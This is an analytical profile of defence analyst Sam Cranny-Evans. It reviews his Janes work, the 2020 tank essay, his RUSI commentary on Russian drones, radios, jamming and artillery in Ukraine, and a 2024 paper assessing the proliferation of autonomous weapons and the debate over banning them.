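# Sam Cranny-Evans: a defence analyst's work at Janes, RUSI and after

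## From War Studies to armoured vehicles at Janes, to 2021

Sam Cranny-Evans is a British defence analyst who writes about land warfare, including armoured vehicles, artillery, military communications and the growing use of autonomous systems. He has researched autonomous weapons at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, and has worked for Helsing, a company that develops artificial intelligence for armed forces. Much of his work concerns how an army finds a target and strikes it in time, which is relevant to military AI because armed forces now want software to do part of that job.

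Cranny-Evans graduated from the University of Kent in 2012 with first class honours in War Studies. His dissertation was on the morale of the Russian population during the Second World War, according to the author note in *The tank is dead. Long live the tank* (Wavell Room, 2020), an essay he wrote with two colleagues. He later worked at the Janes Information Group for five years, rising to lead analyst for land warfare platforms, meaning vehicles and the weapons they carry.

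Janes is a commercial publisher of military reference works. It sells armed forces, security organisations and arms manufacturers what Janes' *Land Warfare Platforms* (2024) describes as verified open-source intelligence, meaning checked information from public sources. Janes charges $1,032 for the print edition of one 2019/20 yearbook, *Land Warfare Platforms* on tracked vehicles. RUSI is a registered charity that publishes research and holds events on defence and security. The difference affects what an analyst writes. A yearbook entry has to get a vehicle's technical details right, and readers don't need the compiler's opinion of the vehicle. In a think-tank paper, the analyst uses such facts to argue what a government should conclude, so the paper's success depends on the argument.

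Cranny-Evans's main job was the armoured vehicle yearbooks and their online edition. Library catalogues help to date it. Jane's (2016), as the company then spelled its name, credited the 2016–2017 volume to Christopher F. Foss alone. Five years later, Cranny-Evans and Jon Hawkes edited both the 821-page volume on tracked vehicles (Jane's, 2021) and the 801-page volume on wheeled vehicles (Jane's, 2021). Cranny-Evans left for RUSI in October 2021, so he must have arrived at about the time of Foss's edition.

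He also wrote or assisted with more than 500 news articles for Janes. In September 2020, for instance, Cranny-Evans (2020) reported that the 75th Group Army, a formation of China's People's Liberation Army, had received more Type 15 light tanks. His source was an announcement on the Chinese social media service WeChat, with photographs of the ceremony. He noted that the announcement did not name the brigade, and marked the identification then in circulation as unconfirmed. In *PLANMC may be re-equipping for combined arms, multidomain operations*, Dominguez, Cranny-Evans and Cole used a state television broadcast to suggest that China's marines might be getting the same tank. These reports are careful to attribute claims, but their evidence often comes from the military under study, which chooses what to show.

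Alongside the news, he did longer research on the modernisation of the Chinese army, artillery tactics in Ukraine and Russian ideas of escalation management. Escalation management is the use of threats and measured force to control how far a war spreads.

### The tank essay

The essay on tanks appeared on 1 October 2020 on Wavell Room, a British website for debate about defence. Cranny-Evans wrote it with Hawkes, then head of land warfare at Janes, and Mark Cazalet, who edited the company's reference work on air defence. They were answering a view that soldiers often put as a joke, that a tank is like a dinner jacket because you rarely need one, but when you do, nothing else will do. The three call this adage tiresome. They argue, without calling the tank useless, that its worth cannot be judged from the tank alone because it depends on the rest of the force, the state of the technology and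 what the country can afford. They describe the piece as a "Red Team Exercise", a deliberate attack on settled opinion, so it is best read as the case for one side.

Their first evidence comes from recent wars. In February 2020, Turkish forces attacked the Syrian army around Idlib with artillery and missiles from Bayraktar TB2 drones, and Turkey's defence minister claimed that they destroyed 103 tanks and 72 howitzers. The Syrians lacked proper air defence, and their tanks could not make up for it. In Crimea in 2014, a smaller Russian force won by speed and surprise. The three conclude that the presence of tanks mattered no more to either outcome than the temperature. This conclusion goes too far, because the Idlib figures are one side's claim and Crimea fell with so little fighting that it provides almost no evidence about tanks.

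The technical argument is stronger and reflects Cranny-Evans's years of compiling yearbooks. Designers put a tank's thickest armour at the front, but fighting in towns exposes the vehicle from every side and from above. The three expected new anti-tank missiles that could penetrate more than 1,500 mm of armour, and some missiles strike the thin roof. Active protection systems, which detect an incoming missile and destroy it before it hits the vehicle, help against many threats, but they could not yet stop missiles diving from above or the long metal darts that tank guns fire. No army had removed armour in exchange for such a system, because ministers would be blamed if a crew died whom the old armour might have saved. Armies therefore add the new protection on top of the old, and most modern tanks have gained 10 to 20 tonnes over their service lives without matching improvements to the engine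 or running gear.

A heavier tank with the same track area puts more pressure on the ground, so it can cross less terrain and an enemy can more easily predict its route. The three report that in recent wargames enemy fire destroyed whole formations on predictable routes before they reached their forming-up points, and that lighter forces would have escaped. They give no reference for these games, which is a weakness because their argument that extra weight leads to defeat depends on the games.

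The last part of the essay is about Britain, which was spending around 2 per cent of its GDP on defence. The public preferred to spend on hospitals and schools, and the army was short of recruits, so each soldier in an armoured regiment left one fewer for other units. The Challenger 2 in its heaviest wartime fit weighed 74.8 tonnes, more than any other NATO tank, and modern missiles could still defeat it. The three thought 200 British tanks were unlikely to decide the result of a war with Russia.

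The three conclude that the tank is not dead, but that the answer depends on whose tank it is. Russia would mostly fight near its own borders with lighter vehicles, and in Poland's most likely war the Russian tanks would come to the Poles. For Britain, they suggest that modern infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers as well as a cannon and anti-tank missiles, might be a credible alternative. This is the weakest part of the essay. They admit that lighter vehicles are "no more or less overmatched" by modern weapons than tanks are, so the case for these vehicles rests on price, ease of transport and usefulness in small wars. They write little about how such vehicles would do the tank's job of leading an assault against a prepared enemy. The Canadian Army's site Line of Sight reprinted the essay in October 2021 as Hawkes, Cranny-Evans and Cazalet's *The tank is dead. Long live the tank!*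 (2021).

### Drones and the reconnaissance-fire complex

Some of the evidence in the tank essay came from Cranny-Evans's own earlier work. In March 2020 he had published "Eyes in the Sky Part 1", on the Orlan-10, a small Russian reconnaissance drone, and its effect on Russian gunnery. It appeared in *International Defence Review*, a Janes magazine, and a second part on Idlib followed in April. According to the Wavell Room essay, the March article found that Russian forces in Ukraine had paired the drone with the 2S1 Gvozdika, a Soviet-era 122 mm self-propelled howitzer, and had inflicted heavy losses in a short time: four radars, 37 vehicles, a munitions depot and 310 Ukrainian personnel.

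The essay's source for the pairing is a presentation by a Russian artillery academy and the Special Technology Centre, which makes the Orlan-10. If the tally of losses comes from the same slides, it is the developers' count of their own success and deserves some suspicion. The method is easier to believe, because Russia was practising it openly. In *Russia integrates Orlan-10 into 2S5 formations for increased lethality*, Cranny-Evans described an exercise with 2,000 troops in the Amur region of Russia's far east, where Orlan-10s supplied live coordinates to crews of another old howitzer, the 2S5. The Russian military district claimed that the guns destroyed mock command posts with a single salvo.

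Russians call such an arrangement a reconnaissance-fire complex. It links reconnaissance directly to tactical weapons, so that they strike a target soon after someone finds it. *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age* (Grau and Bartles, 2018) traces the idea to the Soviet Union, which also planned a reconnaissance-strike complex to do the same at longer range with missiles and aircraft. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reproduces a scheme in which reconnaissance-fire covers the zone up to 40 km behind the enemy's front line, and reconnaissance-strike covers the zone from there to about 200 km.

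Two people usually operate the drone, one probably flying it and the other working its sensors. When they see a target, they locate it, most simply by its position relative to a terrain feature on a digital map, and pass the data on. Grau and Bartles found that the drone did not communicate with the guns' fire control, though the word "complex" might suggest that it did. Its operators gave the coordinates to observers in an artillery reconnaissance vehicle, often sitting beside them, and the observers relayed them to the battery's fire direction centre. The officer there worked out how to aim the guns, taking the weather into account. In the Amur exercise, a radar tracked balloons to measure temperature, humidity and wind. When the guns fire, the drone crew watches where the shells land and sends back corrections. The battery normally moves after a short burst of fire, before the enemy can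 fire back.

A Russian general quoted by Grau and Bartles said the cycle took "literally 10 seconds", while reports from exercises in the Urals gave three to four minutes. Ten seconds is hard to believe, because two sets of people relay the coordinates by hand. Three or four minutes is plausible, and quick enough to catch a unit that has halted.

Electronic warfare and loitering munitions often accompany the complex. Electronic warfare means detecting, intercepting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radio, radar and navigation signals, and protecting one's own. Russian units also use the Orlan-10 for this. A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. It shortens the chain because one aircraft both watches the target and strikes it. According to *Russia Struggling To Integrate Its Most Effective Unmanned System*, published in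 the US Army bulletin Red Diamond in 2024, Orlan crews were by then passing targets to both artillery and the operators of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition.

### Zelenopillya

The strike that made the Russian method famous took place on 11 July 2014. Battalions from three Ukrainian brigades had gathered near Zelenopillya, nine kilometres from the Russian border, to cut the supply lines of the separatists in Luhansk. The historian Shawn Woodford gives the fullest account in the Dupuy Institute's *The Russian Artillery Strike That Spooked The U.S. Army* (2017). At about half past four in the morning, a barrage hit the Ukrainians for some three minutes. Analysts thought the rockets carried a mixture of mines, anti-tank submunitions and thermobaric explosives, which kill by heat and blast.

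Accounts differ over the minutes before the barrage. Collins and Morgan, two US Army officers, describe drones overhead and cyberattacks on Ukrainian command and communications systems. In *A Russia revolution*, a later briefing for the British Army's think tank, CHACR, Cranny-Evans mentions the drones and reported jamming of tactical radios. Accounts of the losses also differ. Ukraine's defence ministry acknowledged 19 dead and 93 wounded, other sources claimed up to 36 dead, and Collins and Morgan write of at least 30 killed and hundreds wounded. Kyiv published no figure for vehicle losses, though one survivor said the barrage had almost entirely destroyed a battalion of the 79th Airmobile Brigade.

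As an example of the reconnaissance-fire complex, Zelenopillya is only partly documented. The drones and the three minutes of rockets that followed are well documented, but none of these accounts establishes how the coordinates got from the drone crew to the launchers, or how quickly. Correction can hardly have mattered much in so short a barrage with weapons that blanket an area. Because the force was in camp, a position some hours old might have served the Russians just as well.

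Sources also define reconnaissance-fire differently. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* reserves the term for strikes with precision munitions, such as the laser-guided Krasnopol shell, which excludes a barrage of unguided rockets. Grau and Bartles are less strict. They think guided shells are the best choice, but accept that rapid massed fire with ordinary shells may do the same damage for less money.

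Even so, Zelenopillya and other Russian advances prompted the US Army to begin a study of what it called Russian New Generation Warfare, and many observers came to assume that any NATO force near Russian troops would face accurate fire within minutes. Cranny-Evans later cautioned against that assumption. In the CHACR briefing he judges that Russia was probably experimenting in 2014. The presentation on the Orlan-10 and the 2S1, supposedly a leak from the Russian defence ministry, indicated that the Russians were still gathering data on how to make drone and gun work together. Army Recognition's *Russia is testing artillery Drones to increase firing range* (2015) also describes the use of small drones to guide artillery as an idea under test.

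Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that in the battles of Debaltseve and Donetsk Airport in 2014 and 2015, Russian units routinely hit Ukrainian forces within minutes of finding them, though on a small scale. These strikes could not show whether the whole Russian army could do the same. By 2018 Grau and Bartles considered the system battle-tested and part of Russia's regular artillery capabilities, but much of their evidence came from Russian military journals, official statements and exercises.

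Cranny-Evans kept working on this subject after he left Janes. From October 2021 he was a research analyst at RUSI, specialising in C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), the systems a force uses to find targets, share information and give orders.

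## RUSI and the full-scale war in Ukraine, 2021–2023

Cranny-Evans began the C4ISR post as a specialist on China and held it until December 2022. In November 2021, the RUSI podcast *Western Way of War* introduced him as the institute's latest recruit and a researcher on the People's Liberation Army. The episode covered the modernisation of China's ground forces since 1980 and whether Chinese electronic warfare was as good as Russia's, which was then usually seen as the standard. In *The China Military Report* (2022), published three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, he described how Chinese ground forces use electronic warfare to shape the battlefield and protect themselves. He also began his research on autonomous weapons in this period.

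The article on China was part of the Red Team project, which Cranny-Evans helped set up. According to RUSI's *The Red Team Project*, it aims to stop Western analysts from "mirror imaging", or assuming that an opponent thinks and fights as they would. The topics of its reports include Chinese blockade operations and army logistics, corruption in the Russian forces, and Russia's Iranian-made drones. Guest authors, including Grau and Bartles, wrote some of the reports.

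RUSI's *Technical Reflections on Russia’s Armoured Fighting Vehicles*, which Cranny-Evans wrote with his colleague Sidharth Kaushal, is typical of the approach. It explains why Russian tanks in Ukraine were photographed with their turrets blown off. From the T-64 onwards, Soviet designers put 22 rounds in a rotating carousel beneath the turret so that an automatic loader could replace the fourth crew member and the tank could be lower and lighter. A missile that gets through the thinner side or roof armour may therefore set off the ammunition and kill the whole crew. The photographs had given the impression that Ukraine had found the antidote to the tank, but Russian crews had already discovered this weakness in Chechnya, and Western armies had seen it in Iraq in 1991.

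They add that a photograph of a wrecked tank does not show what the tank did before it burned. To show how much depends on tactics, they cite a simulation of 73 Easting, a tank battle of the 1991 Gulf War. When the modellers gave Iraq's T-72s proper reconnaissance and infantry support, the Iraqis still lost but destroyed 50 American vehicles. The point about design is convincing, but the simulation is weaker evidence because the modellers assumed a competence that Russian units often lacked in 2022.

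In *The Chechens*, a RUSI commentary from that autumn, Cranny-Evans made a similar point about the forces of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya. Ukrainian soldiers who had fought these troops described them as a serious opponent, even though the troops' own TikTok videos had made them look ridiculous.

### Russian radios

The invasion began on 24 February 2022, and within days military radio was in the news. Cranny-Evans and Thomas Withington, a RUSI associate fellow who writes about electronic warfare, finished RUSI's *Russian Comms in Ukraine* on 4 March. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National covered it six days later, in Harding's *Invasion hindered by 'serious weaknesses' of Russian military radios* (2022).

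Russia had radios with good specifications. The R-187P1 Azart, which units began to receive in 2017, is a digital handset with built-in encryption and a range of about 18 km. It serves alongside the R-168 Akveduk family, which dates from about 2000. Akveduk sets in command vehicles reach about 20 km on very high frequency (VHF) and 350 km on high frequency (HF). HF goes further because the signal bounces off the ionosphere, a charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and comes down beyond the horizon. A Russian airborne soldier captured near Kyiv was carrying both an Azart and an Akveduk.

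Other Russians were using mobile phones and, apparently, a BaoFeng UV-82HP, a cheap Chinese civilian handset. HF operators were sending unencrypted messages. Cranny-Evans and Withington suggest several reasons but do not claim to have proved any. Russia may have had far fewer modern sets than its defence ministry implied. In 2021 there were reports of a fraud investigation into the Azart's manufacturer and senior officers, and users on Russian forums complained about its batteries. Distance may also have been a factor. A prisoner said that officers kept moving away from the fighting until nobody could reach them by radio, which would explain the phones.

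The HF traffic was harder to explain. The operators might not have cared who was listening, might have been sending false messages on purpose, or might have had no working encryption. Deception looks the least likely because, according to anecdotal reports, intercepted messages matched what Russian units then did.

When an army uses unencrypted radio, its enemy can listen, locate the transmitter, follow the unit as it moves, jam the channel or send false orders on it. HF is especially revealing because higher commands use it, so a located transmitter may be a command post. When the commentary appeared, these were mostly opportunities for Ukraine, and few resulting Russian losses had been documented. Harding noted that three senior Russian officers had died in a week and that their communications might have revealed their positions, but nobody could verify this. A later study, *The Underwhelming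 Performance Of Russian Land Forces Electronic Warfare*, gives a firmer example. Russian airborne troops discussed their coming assault on Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv, over open radio networks, which gave Ukraine useful intelligence.

The open sources behind the commentary varied in quality. The photograph of the BaoFeng came from social media, and the two authors could not confirm the radio's origin. The prisoner was speaking in captivity. The unencrypted HF traffic was the best evidence, since anyone with a suitable receiver could hear it. Both men pointed out that they were not in Ukraine and that the war was a week old.

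Cranny-Evans was more careful about intercepts than much of the coverage. In the Financial Times' *Ukraine's battle of the airwaves*, he warned that both sides were running aggressive information campaigns, so analysts had to check recordings against other sources. Sightings of Russian soldiers with unencrypted radios, for example, made intercepts of unencrypted transmissions more credible, and vice versa. In The Times' *Ukrainian agents on cyberoffensive against Russian troops*, he added that the communications problems were mainly in the north and that some Russian units had secure satellite equipment. He said Ukraine's security service was choosing recordings that suggested chaos everywhere and would keep the militarily valuable ones to itself. On this reasoning, even a large number of published intercepts cannot show how common the problems were.

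He followed his own rule less strictly in *Is Russia Improving Its Battlefield Communications in Ukraine?*, which he wrote for The National Interest after 15 March. He saw signs of recovery, including satellite sets in the field and videos of the reconnaissance-fire complex at work. The videos suggested a functioning network, but the Russian defence ministry had released them and had good reason to leave out failures, so they showed only that the network worked on some occasions.

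### The missing electronic warfare

Analysts had expected Russia to jam Ukrainian communications heavily but saw little sign of it in the first weeks of the war. Cranny-Evans was reluctant to conclude that it was not happening, and gave two reasons in The EurAsian Times' *Russia’s Electronic Warfare Capability ‘Exposed’ In Ukraine War* (2022). Good electronic warfare is narrowly targeted, so outsiders may not notice it, and the Ukrainians "will be the last to admit" to trouble with their communications. The caution was sensible, but the same reasoning could explain any lack of reported jamming, however long it lasted, so it cannot serve as a permanent answer.

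Later research supports him on the fighting around Kyiv. Bateman (2022) concluded in *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* that traditional jamming gave the Russians a tactical advantage there. One participant quoted in *The Underwhelming Performance* called Russian electronic warfare "vicious and effective" at the start of the battle, and some Ukrainian units had to send messages by courier. Russia also jammed air defence radars and satellite navigation. HawkEye 360, a company that detects radio emissions from space, had been recording the navigation jamming since November 2021.

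Away from Kyiv, however, *The Underwhelming Performance* found little jamming of Ukrainian tactical radios, so the apparent lack of jamming there seems to have been mostly real. The paper attributes this to congested roads. Marsh and woodland kept the Russian columns on the roads, and commanders did not want to risk large, conspicuous jamming vehicles in the traffic. Many of these vehicles stayed behind the border, out of range. Forward units may have had only smaller equipment, such as a backpack jammer with a range of about 7 km and a vehicle with a range of about 20 km. This would explain why jamming was severe in some places and almost absent in others.

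Cranny-Evans and Withington had also suggested in March that the Russians might be holding back because jamming would cut off the civilian phones and radios their own troops relied on. A later RUSI report, quoted in *Russian Forces Were Suffering From ‘Electronic Fratricide’ Within Days of Attacking Ukraine*, partly supports this. Russian jamming was at first very effective against Ukrainian surface-to-air missile systems, but it also worsened the Russian army's own communications breakdown. Russia reduced it after two days, and Ukrainian missile units that had moved to new positions recovered much of their effectiveness. Russia therefore seems to have held back only after seeing the damage to its own communications. If poor radios contributed to that decision, they also helped Ukraine's air defences recover, which did Russia far more harm than a few intercepted conversations.

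### Artillery and the gunnery problem

In *The Role of Artillery in a War Between Russia and Ukraine*, which RUSI published before the invasion, Cranny-Evans expected the outcome to depend heavily on whether Russia could find Ukrainian forces and whether Ukraine could find and destroy Russian artillery with counter-battery fire. Ukraine had 13 American radars that trace a shell's path back to the gun, as well as its own radars and acoustic sensors. He did not think these were enough to cover the whole front, and he expected the Russians to jam them.

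Many Ukrainian brigades had towed guns, which take several minutes to set up and several more to pack up. The self-propelled 2S3 Akatsiya could move faster but had a range of only 17 km with standard shells, compared with 24 km for the 2S19 Msta-S, which was more common on the Russian side. Ukraine also had limited ammunition and no obvious source of new barrels. Cranny-Evans advised Ukraine to hide and disperse its guns, protect its communications and choose when to fight, to draw Russia into the long war that the Kremlin did not want.

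He returned to the subject in 2023, after leaving the C4ISR post, in *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*. The commentary centres on what gunners call the gunnery problem, the technical difficulty of hitting a target with indirect fire, usually one the crew cannot see. Suppose a howitzer is firing at an enemy gun 20 km away. The crew has to know where both guns are and exactly where its own barrel is pointing, because an error of a tenth of a degree moves the shell about 35 metres to one side. Wind pushes the shell off course. Cold propellant or a worn barrel reduces its speed, so it falls short. A crew that has measured all of this can hit the area with its first rounds. Otherwise it has to fire, watch where the shells land and correct, which gives the enemy time to leave.

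Shells from even a perfectly aimed gun scatter over a cigar-shaped area, so a single howitzer is hard to hit without firing a great many of them. Armies have traditionally compensated with what RUSI calls the weight of fires, the quantity and intensity of shelling needed to achieve an effect. Against infantry spread over 33 hectares, Soviet tables prescribed 600 rounds from twelve 122 mm howitzers within 15 minutes. That is 50 rounds per gun, or one shell for every 550 square metres. Infantry take cover within the first minute, so gunners try to fire most of the rounds in the first five or six minutes, after which heat limits each gun to between one and three rounds a minute. Six guns would each have to fire 100 rounds in the same 15 minutes, well beyond that rate. An army that loses guns, or spreads them out to protect them, may therefore be unable to deliver the fire its doctrine requires.

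In 2022, Cranny-Evans said in The Times' *Ukrainian troops shell Russians with American howitzers* that artillery had destroyed many of the Russian formations whose destruction the public credited to anti-tank missiles. He thought the American M777 would be more accurate than Soviet guns because it establishes its position and aim digitally, whereas crews of the older guns turned a hand crank. This addresses two parts of the gunnery problem, location and direction. But the M777 is a towed gun, so it has the weakness he had pointed out before the war.

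His argument about supply was stronger. He explained in The Washington Post's *Western artillery surging into Ukraine will reshape war with Russia* (2022) that only a few NATO members, including Poland and Bulgaria, made shells for Ukraine's Soviet-era guns, while many more countries made Western ammunition. In The Times' *US self-propelled howitzer packs a punch in Ukraine*, he warned that a small number of new guns might make no difference to the war.

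### What he got right

His main expectation held. Finabel (2024), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, estimates that Russia fired between 20,000 and 60,000 rounds a day in 2022, and Cranny-Evans's 2023 commentary cites reports that artillery caused 70 per cent of Ukrainian casualties. Ukrainian artillery officers told him that Russian counter-battery fire was very fast and accurate when it combined drones with radar. The fastest Russian targeting cycles took three minutes, while others took 30. Three minutes is close to the physical limit, since a 155 mm shell takes 75 seconds to travel 25 km, and it may not be enough time for a towed gun to get away. After Russia called up reservists in September 2022, he wrote in RUSI's *Understanding Russia’s Mobilisation* that he expected artillery to make the greatest difference to what they could contribute.

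Other expectations need qualifying. The summary of the pre-invasion commentary states that Russia's superiority in self-propelled guns and reconnaissance "will prove decisive". By 2023 he credited Russia's artillery with holding off the Ukrainians, a much smaller achievement. He had foreseen Ukraine's ammunition shortage but had not discussed a Russian one, and by 2023 Russia was short of shells too. The jamming of Ukraine's artillery radars remains unproven. *The Underwhelming Performance* found no public information on it and suggested that it had limited success, because a jammer would have to come within range of Ukrainian guns.

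Cranny-Evans's advice to disperse and hide the guns proved sound. The Russians had planned to hit such targets with the laser-guided Krasnopol shell, but someone has to hold a laser on the target, and low cloud badly reduces the shell's accuracy. Many forward observers preferred the greater safety of working through drones. Russia increasingly used the Lancet loitering munition, which Cranny-Evans took as a sign that Russia's older methods were working poorly against scattered guns. He also thought the Lancet a logical choice for an army short of shells.

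He had already written about loitering munitions for a general audience in The Spectator, a British weekly, asking whether the American Switchblade could win the war for Ukraine. The United States was sending at least 100 of these tube-launched weapons, each about the size of a baguette, as part of an $800 million package. That number alone makes it unlikely, since each Switchblade can strike only once and Russia was firing tens of thousands of shells a day. He later learned that even the much larger Lancet often had too small a warhead to destroy a gun, and that crews could often hear it coming and run. One Ukrainian officer had several times seen his gun presented online as destroyed when it still worked.

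In RUSI's 2023 commentary, Cranny-Evans found that the Russians used accurate weapons for some tasks but still relied on massed fire for others. His RUSI colleagues Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, in a report quoted in Business Insider's *The war in Ukraine is pushing Russia away from its WWII-style artillery* (2023), judged that Russia was trying to use fewer and more accurate rounds, and that this would probably make its artillery significantly better over time. Russia later turned to mass precision, the use of accurate weapons in large numbers for tasks once done by heavy unguided fire. This suggests that Watling and Reynolds had identified the more important trend.

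## Autonomous weapons and the move to Helsing, 2022–2024

Cranny-Evans also studied weapons that, unlike the Lancets Russian crews were steering onto Ukrainian guns, might not need an operator. He worked with Paul O'Neill, who had been RUSI's director of military sciences, and Sarah Ashbridge, who had set up the institute's programme on climate change and armed forces. RUSI published their paper on 8 February 2024. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill, Cranny-Evans and Ashbridge, 2024) examines which lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are likely to spread, who will get them and how much trouble they will cause Western armed forces.

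The three reviewed the literature between August 2022 and April 2023 and interviewed three experts. They read documents from NATO, the British government, industry and campaign groups, and followed amateur developers through blogs and YouTube videos. Three interviews are few for such a wide subject, and much of their information on particular weapons comes from the manufacturers. Their classification of the weapons is therefore more useful than their account of any single one.

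They begin with two attacks on Saudi oil plants. In 2006 al-Qaeda attacked the plant at Abqaiq with vehicle bombs, and guards killed the attackers before they could damage it. In 2019, 25 drones and missiles got past advanced air defences and damaged that plant and another at Khurais. The comparison shows how fast accurate weapons had spread, although the three writers do not suggest that any of the 25 chose its own target.

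### What counts as autonomous

States have not agreed on a common definition of LAWS. The three use the definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which covers weapons that, once deployed, "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This minimal definition does not require a weapon to use artificial intelligence or be able to tell a soldier from a civilian. A witness who gave the same definition to a House of Lords committee, in a transcript published by the UK Parliament, said that it covered air defences on warships, active protection systems on tanks and even mines.

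This broad definition suits a study of what might spread, because nobody has to judge how sophisticated the software is. But the three do not keep to it. Several of the weapons they discuss, such as the Israeli Harop and the Hunter 2S from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), rely on a person to choose or approve the target, and they concede that many systems on the market are supervised rather than fully autonomous. By their own definition these are not LAWS, so their survey overstates how far LAWS had spread.

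### Adoption advantage

A weapon spreads only if the force that buys it is better off than it would be with the means it already has. The three call this net benefit the adoption advantage. They test for it by asking whether the weapon does the job at least as well as people or existing weapons, costs less, and is easy enough to develop and deploy that the effort would not be better spent on something else.

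The answer varies from one force to another. A Western army already has artillery, missiles and trained crews. Software would not help its guns hit targets much faster, because Russian gunners working with drones were already close to the physical limit. An armed group with no artillery has much more to gain. Armed forces in peacetime also tend to improve what they have instead of replacing it. The three treat the US Marine Corps as a rare exception because it gave up $16 billion of proven equipment to pay for new technology.

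Weapons that attack air defence radars do well on the tests. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, attacks radars whose signals match a stored catalogue. Software can do this reliably because a radar reveals its position by transmitting, and few civilian devices use the same frequencies. The alternative is to risk expensive aircraft and their pilots or use up scarce long-range missiles. The matching rules are fixed and predictable, and armed forces have used weapons with the same effect for decades. Commanders still have to send the weapons to the right place at the right time, but a force that needs control of the air has an obvious reason to buy them.

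A weapon that must find a tank with a camera is a harder case. Smoke can hide the tank, and good camouflage can remove almost all its visible heat. Shell fragments break lenses. The software must learn from many images, which small states and armed groups can rarely collect except for very predictable settings. Good cameras are expensive, and more computing needs more power, which adds weight. An army that already has drones and guns can have a person look at the picture instead. The camera weapon therefore does poorly on all three tests, unless jamming stops the picture from reaching that person.

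### Three classes of weapon

The three then classify LAWS by how likely they are to spread and how much effect they would have. They call homemade weapons based on civilian technology "minimum viable products", a business term for the simplest version of something that works. They rate these weapons as very likely to spread, because programmers are far more common than nuclear scientists and no government can now withdraw the knowledge.

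They are less consistent about the impact of homemade weapons. The introduction describes it as medium, but a later chapter calls it generally low when the weapons are few, so the difference is mostly one of scale. A single homemade weapon is fragile and unlikely to do more than older means of attack, though the three do not rule out an assassination or an isolated atrocity. Large numbers could cause problems even for a Western army, but an armed group that gathered and converted that many drones would probably attract attention, so large-scale use is less likely.

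Military off-the-shelf weapons are finished products that a government or a rich armed group can buy. The three rate the likelihood as high, though slightly lower than for homemade weapons because of the price and the organisation needed to run them. They expect a greater impact than from homemade weapons. They consider Iran the most worrying supplier, since it has already armed the Houthis in Yemen. Israel has exported the Harpy to countries including China, India and Turkey, and a Chinese company, Ziyan, reportedly sold its armed Blowfish drone to the UAE.

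It is often unclear how autonomous these products are, as with the Lancet. Its manufacturer, Kalashnikov, claimed it could find and hit a target by itself. A captured Lancet contained a computer suited to processing video, which might have helped it track targets or navigate by the terrain. But Russia had used the weapon more than 900 times in Ukraine, and the published footage indicated that an operator was guiding it. The three conclude that there was no firm evidence of fully autonomous attacks. This seems right, though the footage covers only the strikes somebody chose to release.

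"Boutique" weapons are the most advanced class, and include the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside piloted fighters. They cost billions of dollars to develop, and the few states that can afford them want to keep the technology to themselves, so the three think the weapons are unlikely to spread. Their impact would be the greatest of any class. If a state feared that such weapons could find and destroy its nuclear forces, it would have less time to make decisions in a crisis. The three also credit boutique weapons with a high adoption advantage, although these are neither cheap nor easy to develop, so they evidently weigh their tests against each other and don't require a weapon to pass every one.

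These ratings are incomplete because they mainly measure the effect on Western armed forces and on stability between major powers. In their discussion of boutique weapons, the three raise the danger that states will act more aggressively when they lose fewer lives in war. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues apply the same concern to autonomous weapons generally in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), arguing that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war. If so, cheap weapons in large numbers could be destabilising even when each does little damage.

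### The case against a ban

Most of the diplomacy on LAWS takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

The three regard a complete ban as impractical. States cannot agree on what they would be banning, much of the technology has civilian uses, and some of the weapons are purely defensive. Armed forces also expect to gain from LAWS, and India, Israel and Russia had said they would not accept a legal instrument. The three therefore want states to regulate particular uses and their consequences, and to focus less on the exact role of the human. They suggest stronger criminal law, export controls that also cover semi-autonomous weapons, and better defences. They think armed forces should take the lead,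 because armed forces control how they choose targets and can write limits into what they buy.

As part of this case, the three argue that a commander remains responsible however autonomous the weapon is, because somebody always decides to buy it and somebody decides to deploy it. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge research affiliate, is less confident. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), he says he thinks responsibility could become unclear between the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state. A drone that flies without a data link may also leave no video or operator's log, which makes an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny.

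This is a serious problem for the RUSI proposal, because nobody can regulate the outcome of an attack without knowing what happened in it. Having a commander to blame also doesn't protect the civilians the weapon hits. The three accept that operators will not understand everything a machine-learning system does in a complex setting. They suggest automating parts of the targeting process but having a person select the target, which is close to what many supporters of a treaty want.

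The supporters could add that a complete ban is not their main demand. According to the RUSI paper, 90 of the CCW's 126 members favoured a binding agreement combining prohibitions with regulation. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called for such an agreement by 2026. Mako opposes pushing for a total ban and prefers international standards that keep human judgement in the decision to kill. The practical dispute is therefore about whether the rules should be binding and how much human control they should require.

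Patricia Lewis, who led Chatham House's work on international security and had earlier directed the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, spoke at the paper's launch. RUSI's page about the event, *Recording*, lists her alongside O'Neill and Cranny-Evans but does not summarise her response.

### The forecasts and the war in Ukraine

By 2026 partly autonomous drones were common in Ukraine. Their software mostly handles terminal guidance, the steering of a weapon in the last part of its flight. The pilot selects a target and locks on to it, and the drone keeps heading for it even if jamming cuts the connection. The Kyiv Independent compared this to focus tracking on a digital camera. Because a person picks the target, these drones fall outside the definition of LAWS.

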